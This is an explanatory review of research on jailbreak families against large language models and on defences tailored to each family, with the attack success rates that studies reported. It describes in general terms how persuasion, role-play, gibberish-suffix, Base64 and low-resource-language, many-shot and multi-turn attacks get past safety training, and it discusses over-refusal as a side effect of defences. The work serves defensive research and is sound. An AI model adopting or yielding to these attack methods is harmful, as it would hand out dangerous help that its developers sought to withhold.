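# Defences Built Against Specific Jailbreak Families and How Far They Cut Attack Success on Frontier Models

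## What is a jailbreak family, and what makes a defence specific to one?

Large language models such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini learn from enormous collections of text, some of which explains how to build weapons, break into computers or defraud people. Developers therefore use safety training to teach the models to refuse requests for that kind of help. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to help anyway. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) described an attacker who submits a modified version of a request the model refuses, and who succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to the original.

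Most of the changes a jailbreak makes to a harmful request can be reused with many other requests. A jailbreak family is a set of jailbreaks that share one format or mechanism, whatever the harmful request. An attack-specific defence is a safeguard designed from, or trained on, examples of one family.

Seven families recur in the research:

- Persuasion attacks restate the request using techniques that people use on each other, such as appeals to authority, emotion or a good cause.
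- Role-play attacks give the model a character, often one without scruples, and ask for the answer in that character's voice.
- Suffix attacks append a string of apparent gibberish that an algorithm has optimised to make refusal less likely; the best known, from 2023, is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).
- Encoding and translation attacks put the request into a cipher, a computer encoding such as Base64, or a language that safety training barely covers, such as Zulu.
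- Tense attacks turn a request for instructions into a question about how people did the thing in the past.
- Many-shot attacks fill the prompt with invented dialogues, sometimes hundreds, in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and put the real request last.
- Multi-turn attacks begin with something harmless and steer the conversation towards the forbidden subject over several messages.

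Researchers don't agree on where one family stops and the next begins. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts 17 attacks into six categories by how the attacker produces the prompt, and puts both Zulu translation and Base64 under obfuscation. *SelfDefend* (2024) and *TERM* (2026), which tests a defence on seven "jailbreak families", both give multilingual attacks a separate category. *SoK* (2026), a survey, groups attacks by dominant mechanism. As *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) points out, most of these schemes classify attacks by form or mechanism, not by the attacker's goal.

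Real attacks also mix families. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI report, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke publicly known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks and counted more than 100 million valid ways to combine them. They rewrote the public prompts instead of copying them because they expected developers to have patched the exact wording of widely shared ones. They think the underlying mechanism carries over to new prompts. A defence built from collected examples may therefore miss new versions of the same attack, so a good test includes held-out variants, which are changed versions of a known attack that were not used to build the defence.

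FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that unlock a wide range of harmful requests on a given system. A method counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, cyber). In July 2026, 1,000 random combinations of familiar formats yielded 63 universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither that search nor 500 combinations chosen by experts yielded any on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

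### Why safety training leaves gaps

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons jailbreaks work, and most later work starts from them. The first is competing objectives. A model learns to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. In one of their attacks, the user tells the model to begin its reply with a phrase of cheerful agreement. Instruction training rewards the model for following this harmless-looking instruction, and after such an opening, a refusal would be a very unlikely continuation. Role-play works in a similar way, through dense instructions on how to play the character.

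They checked this by changing the wording. On GPT-4, over 32 harmful requests, the agreeable opening succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 6% when a plain greeting replaced it. A list of rules forbidding the usual language of refusal succeeded 25% of the time, and 0% when the rules were reversed.

The other proposed cause is mismatched generalisation. Models learn their general abilities from far more varied text than their safety training contains, so they don't learn to refuse harmful requests that rely on some of those abilities. The standard example is Base64, which encodes ordinary text as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned the encoding and answered 34% of the harmful requests when both request and reply were in Base64. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, mostly because it couldn't interpret the input. Greater capability made the model easier to attack here, and Wei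 and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not fix the mismatch.

Combining the two worked best. An attack that joined Base64 with several other tricks succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-4, although none of the parts tested separately succeeded more than 50% of the time.

These percentages come from 2023 models and are out of date. Defence papers such as *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still use the two causes to sort attacks, but the explanation remains a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could not look inside the commercial models they tested and said that their confirmation was indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and adds that the specific reasons for failure remain poorly understood.

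If the account is roughly right, attack-specific defences are appealing because someone who finds a gap in coverage can cover it, and worrying because the model's other abilities stay as exposed as before. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role-play, and the model refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried. For every request, though, at least one attack of another kind succeeded.

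### Where a defence can act

A developer can intervene in four places. The easiest to change is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, where a sentence or two can warn it about a known trick. The developer can also rewrite the input, so that the model sees a paraphrased, spell-checked or summarised version of what the user typed. A third option is to add classifiers, which are separate models that screen text. An input classifier decides whether the prompt may reach the main model, and an output classifier decides whether the answer may reach the user. Timm and colleagues also recommend screening the main model's written reasoning and internal signals. Finally, the developer can train the main model on examples of the attack paired with refusals.

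Whether a defence is attack-specific depends on what it responds to, not on whether it acts before or after the model answers. A spell-checker that breaks up gibberish suffixes responds to format, and would do the same to a garbled request for a cake recipe. A filter that blocks finished answers containing instructions for making nerve agents responds to subject matter, regardless of how the user obtained them. *AutoJailbreak* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 defences and found that those acting before the model answers often target specific attacks and generalise poorly, while those acting afterwards cannot always guarantee a good answer. The paper's own system sends suspicious prompts to one of two specialists, for strange suffixes or for elaborate cover stories, and then filters the output.

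A defence that looks for harmful subject matter can still depend on format. Wei and colleagues observed that a filter unable to decode Base64 cannot flag a Base64 request, whatever its subject. Many defences fall between the two types, such as a classifier for dangerous chemistry whose training data includes disguised requests.

How a defence is tested matters as much as what kind of defence it is. A static test replays attacks made before the defence existed. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts to the defence by rewording, combining formats or searching automatically for anything that gets through. A low attack success rate in a static test shows that the defence stops most of those earlier attacks, but it is much weaker evidence that the defence would stop someone who knows it is there.

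### What an attack success rate measures

Almost every result in this field is an attack success rate (ASR): the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer, within a stated number of attempts and by a stated judge. The judge is the model, rule or person that decides whether an answer counts. In the form used by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, slightly simplified:

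ASR(J, K) = s / n

Here n is the number of requests in the test, K is the maximum number of answers the attacker may collect for each request, and s is the number of requests for which judge J accepts at least one answer as a success. The attack success rate, s/n, is a fraction of requests, not of answers, so raising K can increase it but never lower it.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 2%, at least one of twenty attempts succeeds about 33% of the time.

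A defence that cuts an attack's success rate from 92% to 2% reduces it by 90 percentage points, or 46-fold. If the attacker gets twenty independent attempts at each request, the same defence cuts success only threefold, from practically 100% to 33%. But the attempts may not be independent. If the 2% comes from one request in fifty that always works and forty-nine that never do, twenty attempts still give 2%. The single-attempt rate is 2% in both cases, so it can't be used on its own to predict success over repeated attempts.

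Repeated sampling alone can produce a high attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 160 requests to Llama 2, a small open model from 2023, without using a jailbreak. They drew 50 answers to each at a very high randomness setting, and 83% of the requests got at least one answer that counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the study by Chu and colleagues had scored 88% on the same model, under a similar but not identical judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2 on 50 other requests. Under their strictest judge, none of the requests succeeded with a single answer, but half did with 100 answers each. Llama 2 is very different from a 2026 flagship model, so the exact rates won't transfer, but the dependence on K, the number of answers drawn per request, will.

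The choice of judge can change the measured attack success rate even more. Nguyen and colleagues used three judges to score eight attacks on three small open models. For translation into rarely used languages, the success rate was 96.0% under a rule that counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase, 62.7% under a trained classifier, and 2.7% under a language model applying a rubric for specific and convincing answers. Many of the supposed successes were just the request translated back into English. For persuasion attacks, the rubric gave a higher rate than the classifier, 52.7% compared with 6.7%, so it is not simply stricter.

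Comparisons of judges with human labels help explain the spread. In the single-author preprint *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four judges with human labels on the same 596 answers. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers, and 84% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three small general-purpose models with a short grading prompt were right about 81% to 94% of the answers they flagged, but they caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. Gao did not test larger judges, which may well do better.

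A judge's false positives matter most when a defence works well. If the true attack success rate falls from 92% to 2%, and the judge catches every harmful answer but also flags 5% of the harmless ones, the measured rate will fall from about 92% to about 7%. The 46-fold improvement will then look like a 13-fold one. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports judges' false positive rates separately for this reason. Conversely, a judge that misses harmful answers can make a mediocre defence look excellent.

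AdvBench, a list of harmful requests released with the GCG attack in 2023, is still widely used, but it contains near-duplicates. Chu and colleagues counted 24 requests about bombs. Many researchers, including Nguyen and colleagues, use a 50-request subset without the near-duplicates, in which each request accounts for two percentage points of the attack success rate. JailbreakBench, released in 2024, provides a fixed list of 100 harmful requests with harmless counterparts and shared scoring tools.

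A longer or more varied list does not guarantee that the requests are harmful. Chu and colleagues built their 160 requests from companies' usage policies, and even the most resistant model answered 31% of them with no jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests on political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Testing a defence on such a list counts answers to acceptable requests as failures of the defence.

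A single attack success rate for a jailbreak family can be misleading, even when the requests, judge and number of attempts are fixed. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers should report how success varies across the variants of an attack, since the rate for one version of role-play may be a poor guide to the rate for another.

ASR doesn't measure how a defence treats harmless requests, so a system that refuses everything gets the best possible score, zero. Refusing or blocking a harmless request is called over-refusal, and researchers measure it as the share of harmless requests that a system rejects. Attack-specific defences are prone to refusing a request because of its format alone. Claude v1.3, for example, refused even a harmless control question when it arrived inside a role-play prompt. Many researchers also run MT-Bench, a set of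 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, reasoning and mathematics, for which a strong model grades the answers. MT-Bench shows whether a defence has made ordinary answers worse, but its questions don't resemble attacks, so a defence can leave the score unchanged and still refuse novelists who ask for a villain's monologue.

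## How well do added instructions and rewritten prompts stop persuasion and role-play attacks?

Early on, researchers tried to stop persuasion and role-play attacks with added instructions and rewritten prompts, because neither defence requires retraining the model. Both kinds of attack use fluent English, so a filter that looks for gibberish lets them through.

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) reported the most detailed early test in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They built an automated persuasion attack, then three defences tailored to it. For the attack, they took 40 techniques from research in psychology, sociology and marketing, ranging from logical appeals and expert endorsement to threats and false promises, and trained a copy of GPT-3.5 to restate a harmful request using any one of them. The restated requests seemed to come from someone with a good reason to ask.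 For example, a request for tips on defrauding old people became a question about how such frauds work, from someone hoping to protect the victims.

The main experiment used the 50-request version of AdvBench. For each request, the researchers tried one technique after another, each in a new conversation, until a GPT-4 judge gave an answer the top harmfulness score of 5. One pass through all 40 techniques counted as a trial, and they allowed ten trials, so the attack could send up to 400 prompts per request. It succeeded on 92% of the requests (46 of 50) against the June 2023 version of GPT-4, 94% against GPT-3.5 and 92% against Llama 2. In a three-trial comparison, it succeeded on none of the requests against Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2.

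Four hundred attempts is generous, but the scoring was strict, since any answer scoring 4 or less counted as a refusal. All of these models are long out of date, so the comparison between defences is now more useful than the absolute rates.

Zeng and colleagues first tried seven existing defences that were not designed to counter persuasion. The two most effective alter the message. Paraphrasing, in which ChatGPT rewords it, left the attack with a 60% success rate on GPT-4, and retokenising, which breaks words into odd fragments, left it with 76%. The other five, most of which delete or scramble parts of the prompt and check how the answer changes, left it with between 80% and 88%. These high rates aren't surprising, since the persuasion lies in the meaning of the message, and a good paraphrase preserves meaning. In the paper's worked example, the paraphraser turned an emotional plea about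 the victims of homemade bombs into much the same plea in different words.

### Three defences built for persuasion

The simplest tailored defence is a single sentence in the system prompt. It tells the model that it is helpful, is not easily persuaded and knows right from wrong. The defence does not change the user's message.

The other two defences put a summariser between the user and the model. In the base version, a prompt tells GPT-4 to state the core question in the user's message, and the target model receives only that summary. The tuned version replaces GPT-4 with a copy of GPT-3.5 trained on 100 examples of the task. Half pair a persuasive prompt with the plain harmful request behind it. The other half pair harmless instructions with ordinary summaries, because a summariser trained only on attacks would learn to find a harmful request in everything.

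| Defence | ASR on GPT-4 | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 8.97 |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 7.99 |
| Retokenise | 76% | 8.75 |
| System prompt | 38% | 8.85 |
| Base summariser | 46% | 6.51 |
| Tuned summariser | 2% | 6.65 |

Only one request got past the tuned summariser on GPT-4. The summariser did about as well on the other two models, leaving attack success at 4% on GPT-3.5 and 2% on Llama 2. The system prompt was less consistent, with attack success at 12% on GPT-3.5 and 30% on Llama 2, but it barely lowered MT-Bench scores, which run from 1 to 10.

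Summarising works because the models already refuse the plain requests. Earlier in the study, GPT-3.5 refused the plain versions of the harmful requests but answered many of the persuasive ones. Persuasion puts a request in a form that safety training didn't cover, and a good summary restores the plain form. In the example about bombs, the tuned summariser reduced a long paragraph to a one-line request for instructions, and GPT-4 replied with its stock refusal. With the system prompt instead, GPT-4 still received the whole emotional plea, and it declined in a longer, softer answer.

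The base summariser probably did much worse than the tuned one because a faithful summary can keep the innocent framing. For example, "How do these frauds work, so that people can avoid them?" is a fair summary of the message about protecting the elderly. The 50 training pairs taught the tuned version to drop the stated reason and keep only the request.

The loss on MT-Bench has a similar explanation. The target model never sees what the user wrote, and ordinary messages are full of details that matter, such as the text to edit, the required format or a reference to the previous answer. Zeng and colleagues give only overall scores, so readers can't check which questions scored lower. But the two summarisers reduced the score by about the same amount, 2.46 and 2.32 points, although only one had been trained on attacks, which suggests that summarising itself causes the loss. If so, the paper's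 proposed remedy of adding more harmless training examples may recover only part of it.

The tuned summariser lowered one model's MT-Bench score from 8.97 to 6.65, but it isn't entirely clear which model. The table lists these scores under GPT-4, while the text gives them for GPT-3.5. The size of the loss is less doubtful, because the summariser also lowered Claude 1's score from 8.31 to 6.04 and Claude 2's from 8.10 to 6.03.

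### How hard was the test?

Zeng and colleagues call their three defences "adaptive" because they are tailored to the attack. They tested the existing defences with persuasive prompts reused from the earlier experiment on undefended models, and they describe no new round of prompt-writing against the tailored ones. The 2% therefore comes from a static test, in which the attack was not adapted to the defences. Since the original attack moved on to the next request as soon as one prompt worked, a replay may also have given the defences far fewer than 400 prompts per request to stop.

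The tuned summariser also had the advantage of training on the style of persuasion it later faced. Its 50 persuasive examples came from the same pool of 230 successful prompts that the researchers had used to train the attack's rewriting model. That model was a copy of GPT-3.5 trained to turn plain requests into persuasive prompts, and the summariser was another copy trained to turn them back. The test used a separate set of requests from AdvBench, so the summariser couldn't simply have memorised the answers. The paper acknowledges that real users may mix techniques in one message or build up to a request over several turns, but it tests neither.

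An attacker who knew about the summariser could look for wordings whose summaries also sound harmless. The study did not test this, but the 46% that got past the base summariser suggests that such wordings exist.

### Effects on other attacks

Zeng and colleagues also tested the tailored defences against two other kinds of attack. In PAIR, a second language model keeps revising a request in response to the target's replies, often ending up with an invented scenario or character. Its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 54% to 14% with the system prompt, 20% with the base summariser and 6% with the tuned one. GCG, the gibberish-suffix attack, failed on every request to GPT-4 even without a defence, so its 0% success rate there with each defence is not evidence that the defences work. On GPT-3.5, its success rate fell from 86% to 0% with the system prompt and to 8% with either summariser.

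Another test used fictional scenarios, which had been a weak point of the Claude models. The researchers combined 77 handwritten templates from a public website with the 50 requests, then used other programs to produce altered versions of the templates, for 26,950 prompts in all. Claude 2 answered 1,269 of them harmfully and Claude 1 answered 69. With the tuned summariser, neither model gave a harmful answer. This is the paper's best evidence that the summariser does more than recognise its training examples, since those contained only persuasion. However, the test was static, and the summariser lowered MT-Bench scores by the same two points.

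The paper suggests from these results that jailbreaks in general may be a form of persuasion, and that even gibberish suffixes might in some sense persuade a model. That seems like a stretch, because a summariser has an obvious reason to drop a string of gibberish, whatever the string does to the model. The system prompt mentions right and wrong as well as persuasion, and the experiment had no comparison prompt that left persuasion out, so almost any reminder to behave well might have had much the same effect.

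### Reminders against role-play

There was already evidence that a general reminder could make jailbreaks much less successful. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) placed the user's message between two short passages telling ChatGPT to be responsible and avoid harmful or misleading content. They took jailbreaks from the same kind of public collection, kept the 58 that worked more than 20% of the time on ChatGPT, and combined each with ten harmful instructions. All but one of the 58 gave the model a character exempt from the usual rules, so this was almost entirely a test against role-play.

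Over five runs, the reminder cut the average success rate on ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, from 67.21% to 19.34%. On GPT-4, the rate fell from 20.00% to 4.65%. The starting rates don't fairly compare the two models, because the researchers had chosen the prompts for their success on ChatGPT.

Unlike Zeng and colleagues' figures, these percentages are shares of all combinations of prompt and instruction, so they don't give the chance that an attacker with the whole list of prompts will succeed. On GPT-4 with the reminder, five of the ten instructions never succeeded, and four of those had rarely or never succeeded without it. Success rates for the other five fell from between 30% and 49% to between about 6% and 15%. For the instruction with the highest remaining rate, eight or nine of the 58 prompts still worked in an average run. Someone free to try every prompt would have obtained answers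 to half the instructions, even though the average success rate was below 5%.

The reminder's effect also depends on the model's existing safety training. On Vicuna, an open model trained with little attention to safety, it only reduced the attack success rate from 86.69% to 69.62%. Putting reminders both before and after the user's message worked better than using either one alone, and a version that GPT-4 had automatically improved worked better still. Requests for misinformation were harder to stop than requests with openly criminal wording, such as blackmail.

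Unlike Zeng and colleagues, Xie and colleagues tested their reminder defence against attacks aimed at it. They wrote two wrappers telling ChatGPT to ignore any instructions outside the user's message. The reminder generally held up, although small changes in wording affected the results. Two fixed wordings are a limited test, because an attacker would keep changing the wording until something worked.

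The reminder's weakness was clearer in a separate experiment on private email addresses. An ordinary jailbreak got ChatGPT to give out an address for 62.6% of the more familiar contacts, and the reminder reduced this to 21.0%. A multi-step version included a forged reply in which ChatGPT seemed to have accepted its new role, and the reminder reduced its success rate only from 93.2% to 80.0%. Xie and colleagues suspect that the apparent agreement weakens the reminder.

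The reminder barely changed most scores across twelve standard language tasks. The largest loss was about four points, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. ChatGPT also became more likely to talk about its responsibilities as an AI. But like MT-Bench, these tasks don't resemble attacks, so they can't show whether the reminder makes the model refuse harmless role-play.

### Asking the model what the user wants

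Intention analysis is meant to make a disguised request plain while keeping its detail. A summariser loses the detail, and a reminder leaves the disguise in place. In *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024), the model first states the essential intention behind the user's message, with attention to safety, ethics and the law. It then receives a second instruction to answer the original message, which remains in full in the conversation, with that intention in mind and without unsafe content.

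On GPT-3.5, intention analysis reduced the average success rate over four attacks from 3.96% to 0.16%, but a self-reminder had already reduced it to 0.78%, which left little room for improvement. The difference was much larger on the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, where intention analysis reduced the average over five attacks from 82.1% to 1.11%, while the self-reminder left it at 49.8%. Zhang and colleagues did not test GPT-4. For most of the attacks, they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which is a crude measure.

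The paper's figures only partly support its claim that the method leaves helpfulness intact. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers over a reference model's on ordinary instructions, GPT-3.5's score fell from 80.3% to 76.6% and Llama 3's from 78.8% to 69.6%, while Vicuna-13B's improved slightly. The extra step also increased GPT-3.5's time per prompt from 6.14 to 8.27 seconds.

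Lu and colleagues tested intention analysis and summarising on GPT-4, among other models, while building their system of specialist defences. For each result, their table gives the jailbreak rate (the percentage of answers containing harmful information), what they call the hallucination rate (the percentage that are harmless but don't address the question) and the alignment rate (the percentage that are refusals). An ordinary ASR would cover only the jailbreak rate, so clear refusals and irrelevant answers would both count simply as successes for the defence.

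The GPT-4 results below are for 96 harmful requests and give the jailbreak, off-topic and refusal percentages in that order. In the first two attacks, software improves the prompt over many rounds, either by having a language model revise it or by mutating the most promising versions. The fixed templates disguise the request with a special format or spread it over several turns. The system-prompt attacks include well-known role-play jailbreaks and instructions never to refuse.

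| Attack | No defence | Summarising | Intention analysis | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision by a language model | 80.2 / 18.6 / 1.2 | 59.4 / 34.4 / 6.2 | 25.0 / 40.6 / 34.4 | 0 / 1.0 / 99.0 |
| Mutation | 65.6 / 7.3 / 27.1 | 29.5 / 50.0 / 20.5 | 0 / 9.5 / 90.5 | 2.3 / 4.5 / 93.2 |
| Fixed templates | 50.7 / 13.2 / 36.1 | 1.0 / 83.1 / 15.9 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 99.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 98.0 |
| System prompts | 7.1 / 5.4 / 70.8 | 22.7 / 11.3 / 66.0 | 11.3 / 13.9 / 74.8 | 0.7 / 2.4 / 96.9 |

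Intention analysis and summarising had similar attack success rates against the fixed templates, but GPT-4 responded differently under each. With intention analysis, it refused 99.0% of the time. With summarising, it refused only 15.9% of the time and gave an irrelevant answer 83.1% of the time. This doesn't fit Zeng and colleagues' explanation that a summary exposes the request and the model then refuses it. More often, the summary seems to have lost the request altogether. Summarising presumably loses some harmless requests too, which fits its poor MT-Bench scores.

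The undefended figures for GPT-4 in the last row add up to only 83.3%, so something is missing or misprinted. Two defences appear to make GPT-4 easier to attack in that row, but if the missing 16.7% were jailbreaks, the undefended rate would be 23.8% and the apparent harm would disappear. The effect does appear on other models, whose figures add up. Against system-prompt attacks, summarising raised the jailbreak rate from 24.5% to 51.0% on GPT-3.5 and from 4.3% to 39.9% on Llama 3. Lu and colleagues suggest that summarising and intention analysis work by removing the templates and system prompts around a request, but that doesn't explain these increases.

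Their results for intention analysis on Vicuna are also far worse than those in the original paper. Vicuna answered 78.3% of the system-prompt attacks harmfully with the defence, compared with 85.1% without it. Zhang and colleagues had reported rates of 0.94% and 3.42% for two sizes of Vicuna on a collection of role-play and similar prompts gathered online. The gap is a good reason not to treat either result as typical, but it isn't strictly a failed replication, because the attacks, the judges and probably the defence's exact wording differed.

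The combined system did best in most of the GPT-4 tests, but this was partly due to its output filter. Lu and colleagues' main results include no harmless requests, so they don't show how often the system wrongly treats one as suspicious.

More recent work has moved away from relying on the model's own statement of what the user wants. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reactivating Alignment*, argue that safety prompts remain vulnerable because an attacker can tell the model to ignore them or push it into a malicious role. Their method, SENTINEL, compares the prompt with the answer while the model is still writing it. A useful answer has to address the real request, however well disguised, so the parts of the prompt that match the answer tend to reveal that request. SENTINEL scores those parts using an internal signal associated with refusal and stops the answer if the score is too high.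 This kept attack success rates below 5% on Mistral-7B and close to 3% on Llama-3-8B. Both are small open models, and the method needs access to a model's internal activations, so a company building on someone else's commercial model couldn't use it.

### The same instruction on two models

*Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2025) includes a more recent test of the one-sentence defence. The researchers used an automated search to find character descriptions that make a model less likely to refuse, then placed them in the system prompt, which chatbot users usually can't edit but developers using a model directly can. Adding a persona cut the refusal rate on 520 AdvBench requests from 99.2% to 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 98.7% to 1.3% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

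The researchers then added an instruction almost identical to Zeng and colleagues', except that it warned the model against adopting a bad persona instead of against persuasion. GPT-4o's refusal rate rose to 48.5%, but GPT-4o-mini's reached only 5.0%. Both models received the same instruction, although each faced a persona that the search had found for that model. The benefit on GPT-4o also depended on the requests. On 1,200 jailbreak prompts from another benchmark, TrustLLM, the instruction raised its refusal rate from 2.2% to only 18.8%.

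Paraphrasing the persona worked more evenly across the two models, restoring refusals to 26.7% of AdvBench requests on GPT-4o and 30.2% on GPT-4o-mini. A longer prompt telling the model to put safety first restored them to 16.2% and 18.5%. The best defence on GPT-4o was the worst on GPT-4o-mini, so a developer who chose an instruction by testing one model could easily choose the wrong one for the other. The tests were also static, because the researchers didn't rerun their search with the defences in place.

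The personas almost eliminated refusals, but on AdvBench they barely raised the rate of harmful answers (the ASR), which went from 3.7% to 4.4% on GPT-4o and from 4.8% to 5.0% on GPT-4o-mini. Instead of refusing, the models mostly sidestepped the request. The personas had a larger effect when the researchers combined them with Zeng and colleagues' persuasion attack. With one answer per request, the ASR on GPT-4o rose from 54.6% for persuasion alone to 71.2% for persuasion with a persona. The researchers tested the three defences only on the persona by itself, so their results don't show whether any of them would have reduced the 71.2%.

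## Can a filter recognise an attack by the look of its text?

Unlike persuasion and role-play attacks, gibberish suffixes and encoded requests look odd, so a developer can try to catch them without working out what the user wants. Perplexity is the usual measure of how odd a text looks.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity measures how poorly those probabilities predict a particular text. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, give the standard formula for a text x of t tokens:

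PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

Here p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token i given all the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all t tokens. If the average log-probability is −3 per token, the perplexity is e³, or about 20, so the model predicts each token about as well as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely ones. An average of −7 gives a perplexity of about 1,100. A perplexity filter flags any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

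A long prompt can hide a short stretch of gibberish. If a 20-token suffix has an average log-probability of −10 and the other 180 tokens average −3, the whole prompt averages −3.7, which gives a perplexity of only about 40. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short runs of tokens separately. A ten-token window inside the same suffix would have a perplexity of about 22,000.

Harmless text can also have high perplexity. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the small model GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is goodd" a perplexity of 1,045. Perplexities from different language models also aren't comparable, according to *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), so a developer who changes the scoring model has to set the threshold again.

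### Tests on gibberish suffixes

The original tests, both from 2023, used GCG suffixes. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tried a plain filter and a ten-token windowed filter on five small open models. They set each threshold at the highest score of any AdvBench request without a suffix, so that the filters would react to the suffix and not to the request. Without a filter, the ASR ranged from 4% to 96%. The plain filter caught every attack on four of the models and 99% on the fifth, and the windowed filter caught every attack on all five.

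False alarms were more of a problem. The plain filter wrongly flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The windowed rate varied from 2.5% to 16% depending on which model calculated the perplexity. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, the plain filter would flag about 63 harmless prompts for every attack it caught. Jain and colleagues thought rejecting so many harmless prompts would be untenable, and suggested sending flagged prompts to another defence or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

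Alon and Kamfonas looked more closely at where false alarms come from, using GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 prompts generated with GCG and about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts scored above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these ordinary prompts were very short, and the causes of their high scores included code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols and languages other than English.

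To fix this, Alon and Kamfonas also considered prompt length. A suffix makes a prompt longer, so a long prompt with high perplexity is more suspicious than a short one. They trained a small classifier on perplexity and length alone, and it caught 355 of the 359 real suffix attacks in the test set. The paper's overall scores imply only about one false alarm in roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts. That is much better than the plain filter, but most of the ordinary prompts came from question-answering and training collections, and they acknowledge that a sample closer to real use would be better.

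Both tests were mainly static, but Jain and colleagues also adapted the attack to favour suffixes with low perplexity. Almost all the new suffixes could get past the plain filter, but only about 20% got past the windowed one, rising to 32% at the most evasive suffix length they tried. Lowering perplexity further made the suffixes ineffective. They attributed these limits to the weak search methods available in 2023 and left open whether better ones would succeed.

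### Scrambling the prompt and taking a vote

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) also exploits the odd form of optimised suffixes, but it relies on their fragility instead of measuring how odd they are. On Vicuna and Llama 2, GCG succeeded 98% and 51% of the time, but randomly replacing 10% of the suffix's characters cut both rates to below 1%. The same damage should leave an ordinary request mostly understandable, because language models, like people, can read a sentence with a few typos.

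The defence doesn't need to know whether a prompt contains a suffix, or where it is. It works as follows:

1. Make several copies of the prompt, for example ten, and randomly change a small percentage of the characters in each copy.
2. Send every copy to the model.
3. Have a judge decide whether each answer is a successful jailbreak.
4. Take a majority vote over the answers.
5. Return a randomly chosen answer from the winning side.

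SmoothLLM's vote amplifies whichever result is more common. If an attack survives the changes in 20% of the copies of a prompt, it wins a vote among ten copies only 0.6% of the time, counting a tie as safe. If it survives in 60% of copies, it wins about 63% of the time, so the vote doesn't help. SmoothLLM should therefore work well against a string that depends on exact characters and much less well against a story that still makes sense with typos.

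Robey and colleagues' results on the GPT models fit this. Using requests from JailbreakBench, they compared SmoothLLM with a perplexity filter and with a rule that deletes words not found in a dictionary. SmoothLLM used ten copies of each prompt, with 5% of the characters changed in each copy. One of the two attacks was PAIR, whose prompts are in fluent English.

| Attack and defence | ASR on GPT-3.5 | ASR on GPT-4 |
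|---|---|---|
| GCG, no defence | 34% | 1% |
| GCG, dictionary rule | 4% | 1% |
| GCG, perplexity filter | 1% | 0% |
| GCG, SmoothLLM | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR, no defence | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR, dictionary rule | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR, perplexity filter | 15% | 43% |
| PAIR, SmoothLLM | 12% | 25% |

Against GCG on GPT-3.5, SmoothLLM did no better than the perplexity filter, which takes much less compute. On GPT-4, as in Zeng and colleagues' tests, GCG hardly worked even without a defence. Another table in the same paper gives SmoothLLM's rate on GPT-4 as 3% instead of 0%, but GCG succeeded only 1% of the time without a defence, so neither figure is much help in judging SmoothLLM.

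SmoothLLM wasn't designed to stop PAIR, but it halved the attack's success rate on GPT-4, to a quarter of requests. The perplexity filter worked well against PAIR on GPT-3.5 but poorly on GPT-4. The filter's decision doesn't depend on the model being attacked, so the difference probably comes from the prompts, which PAIR develops separately for each target.

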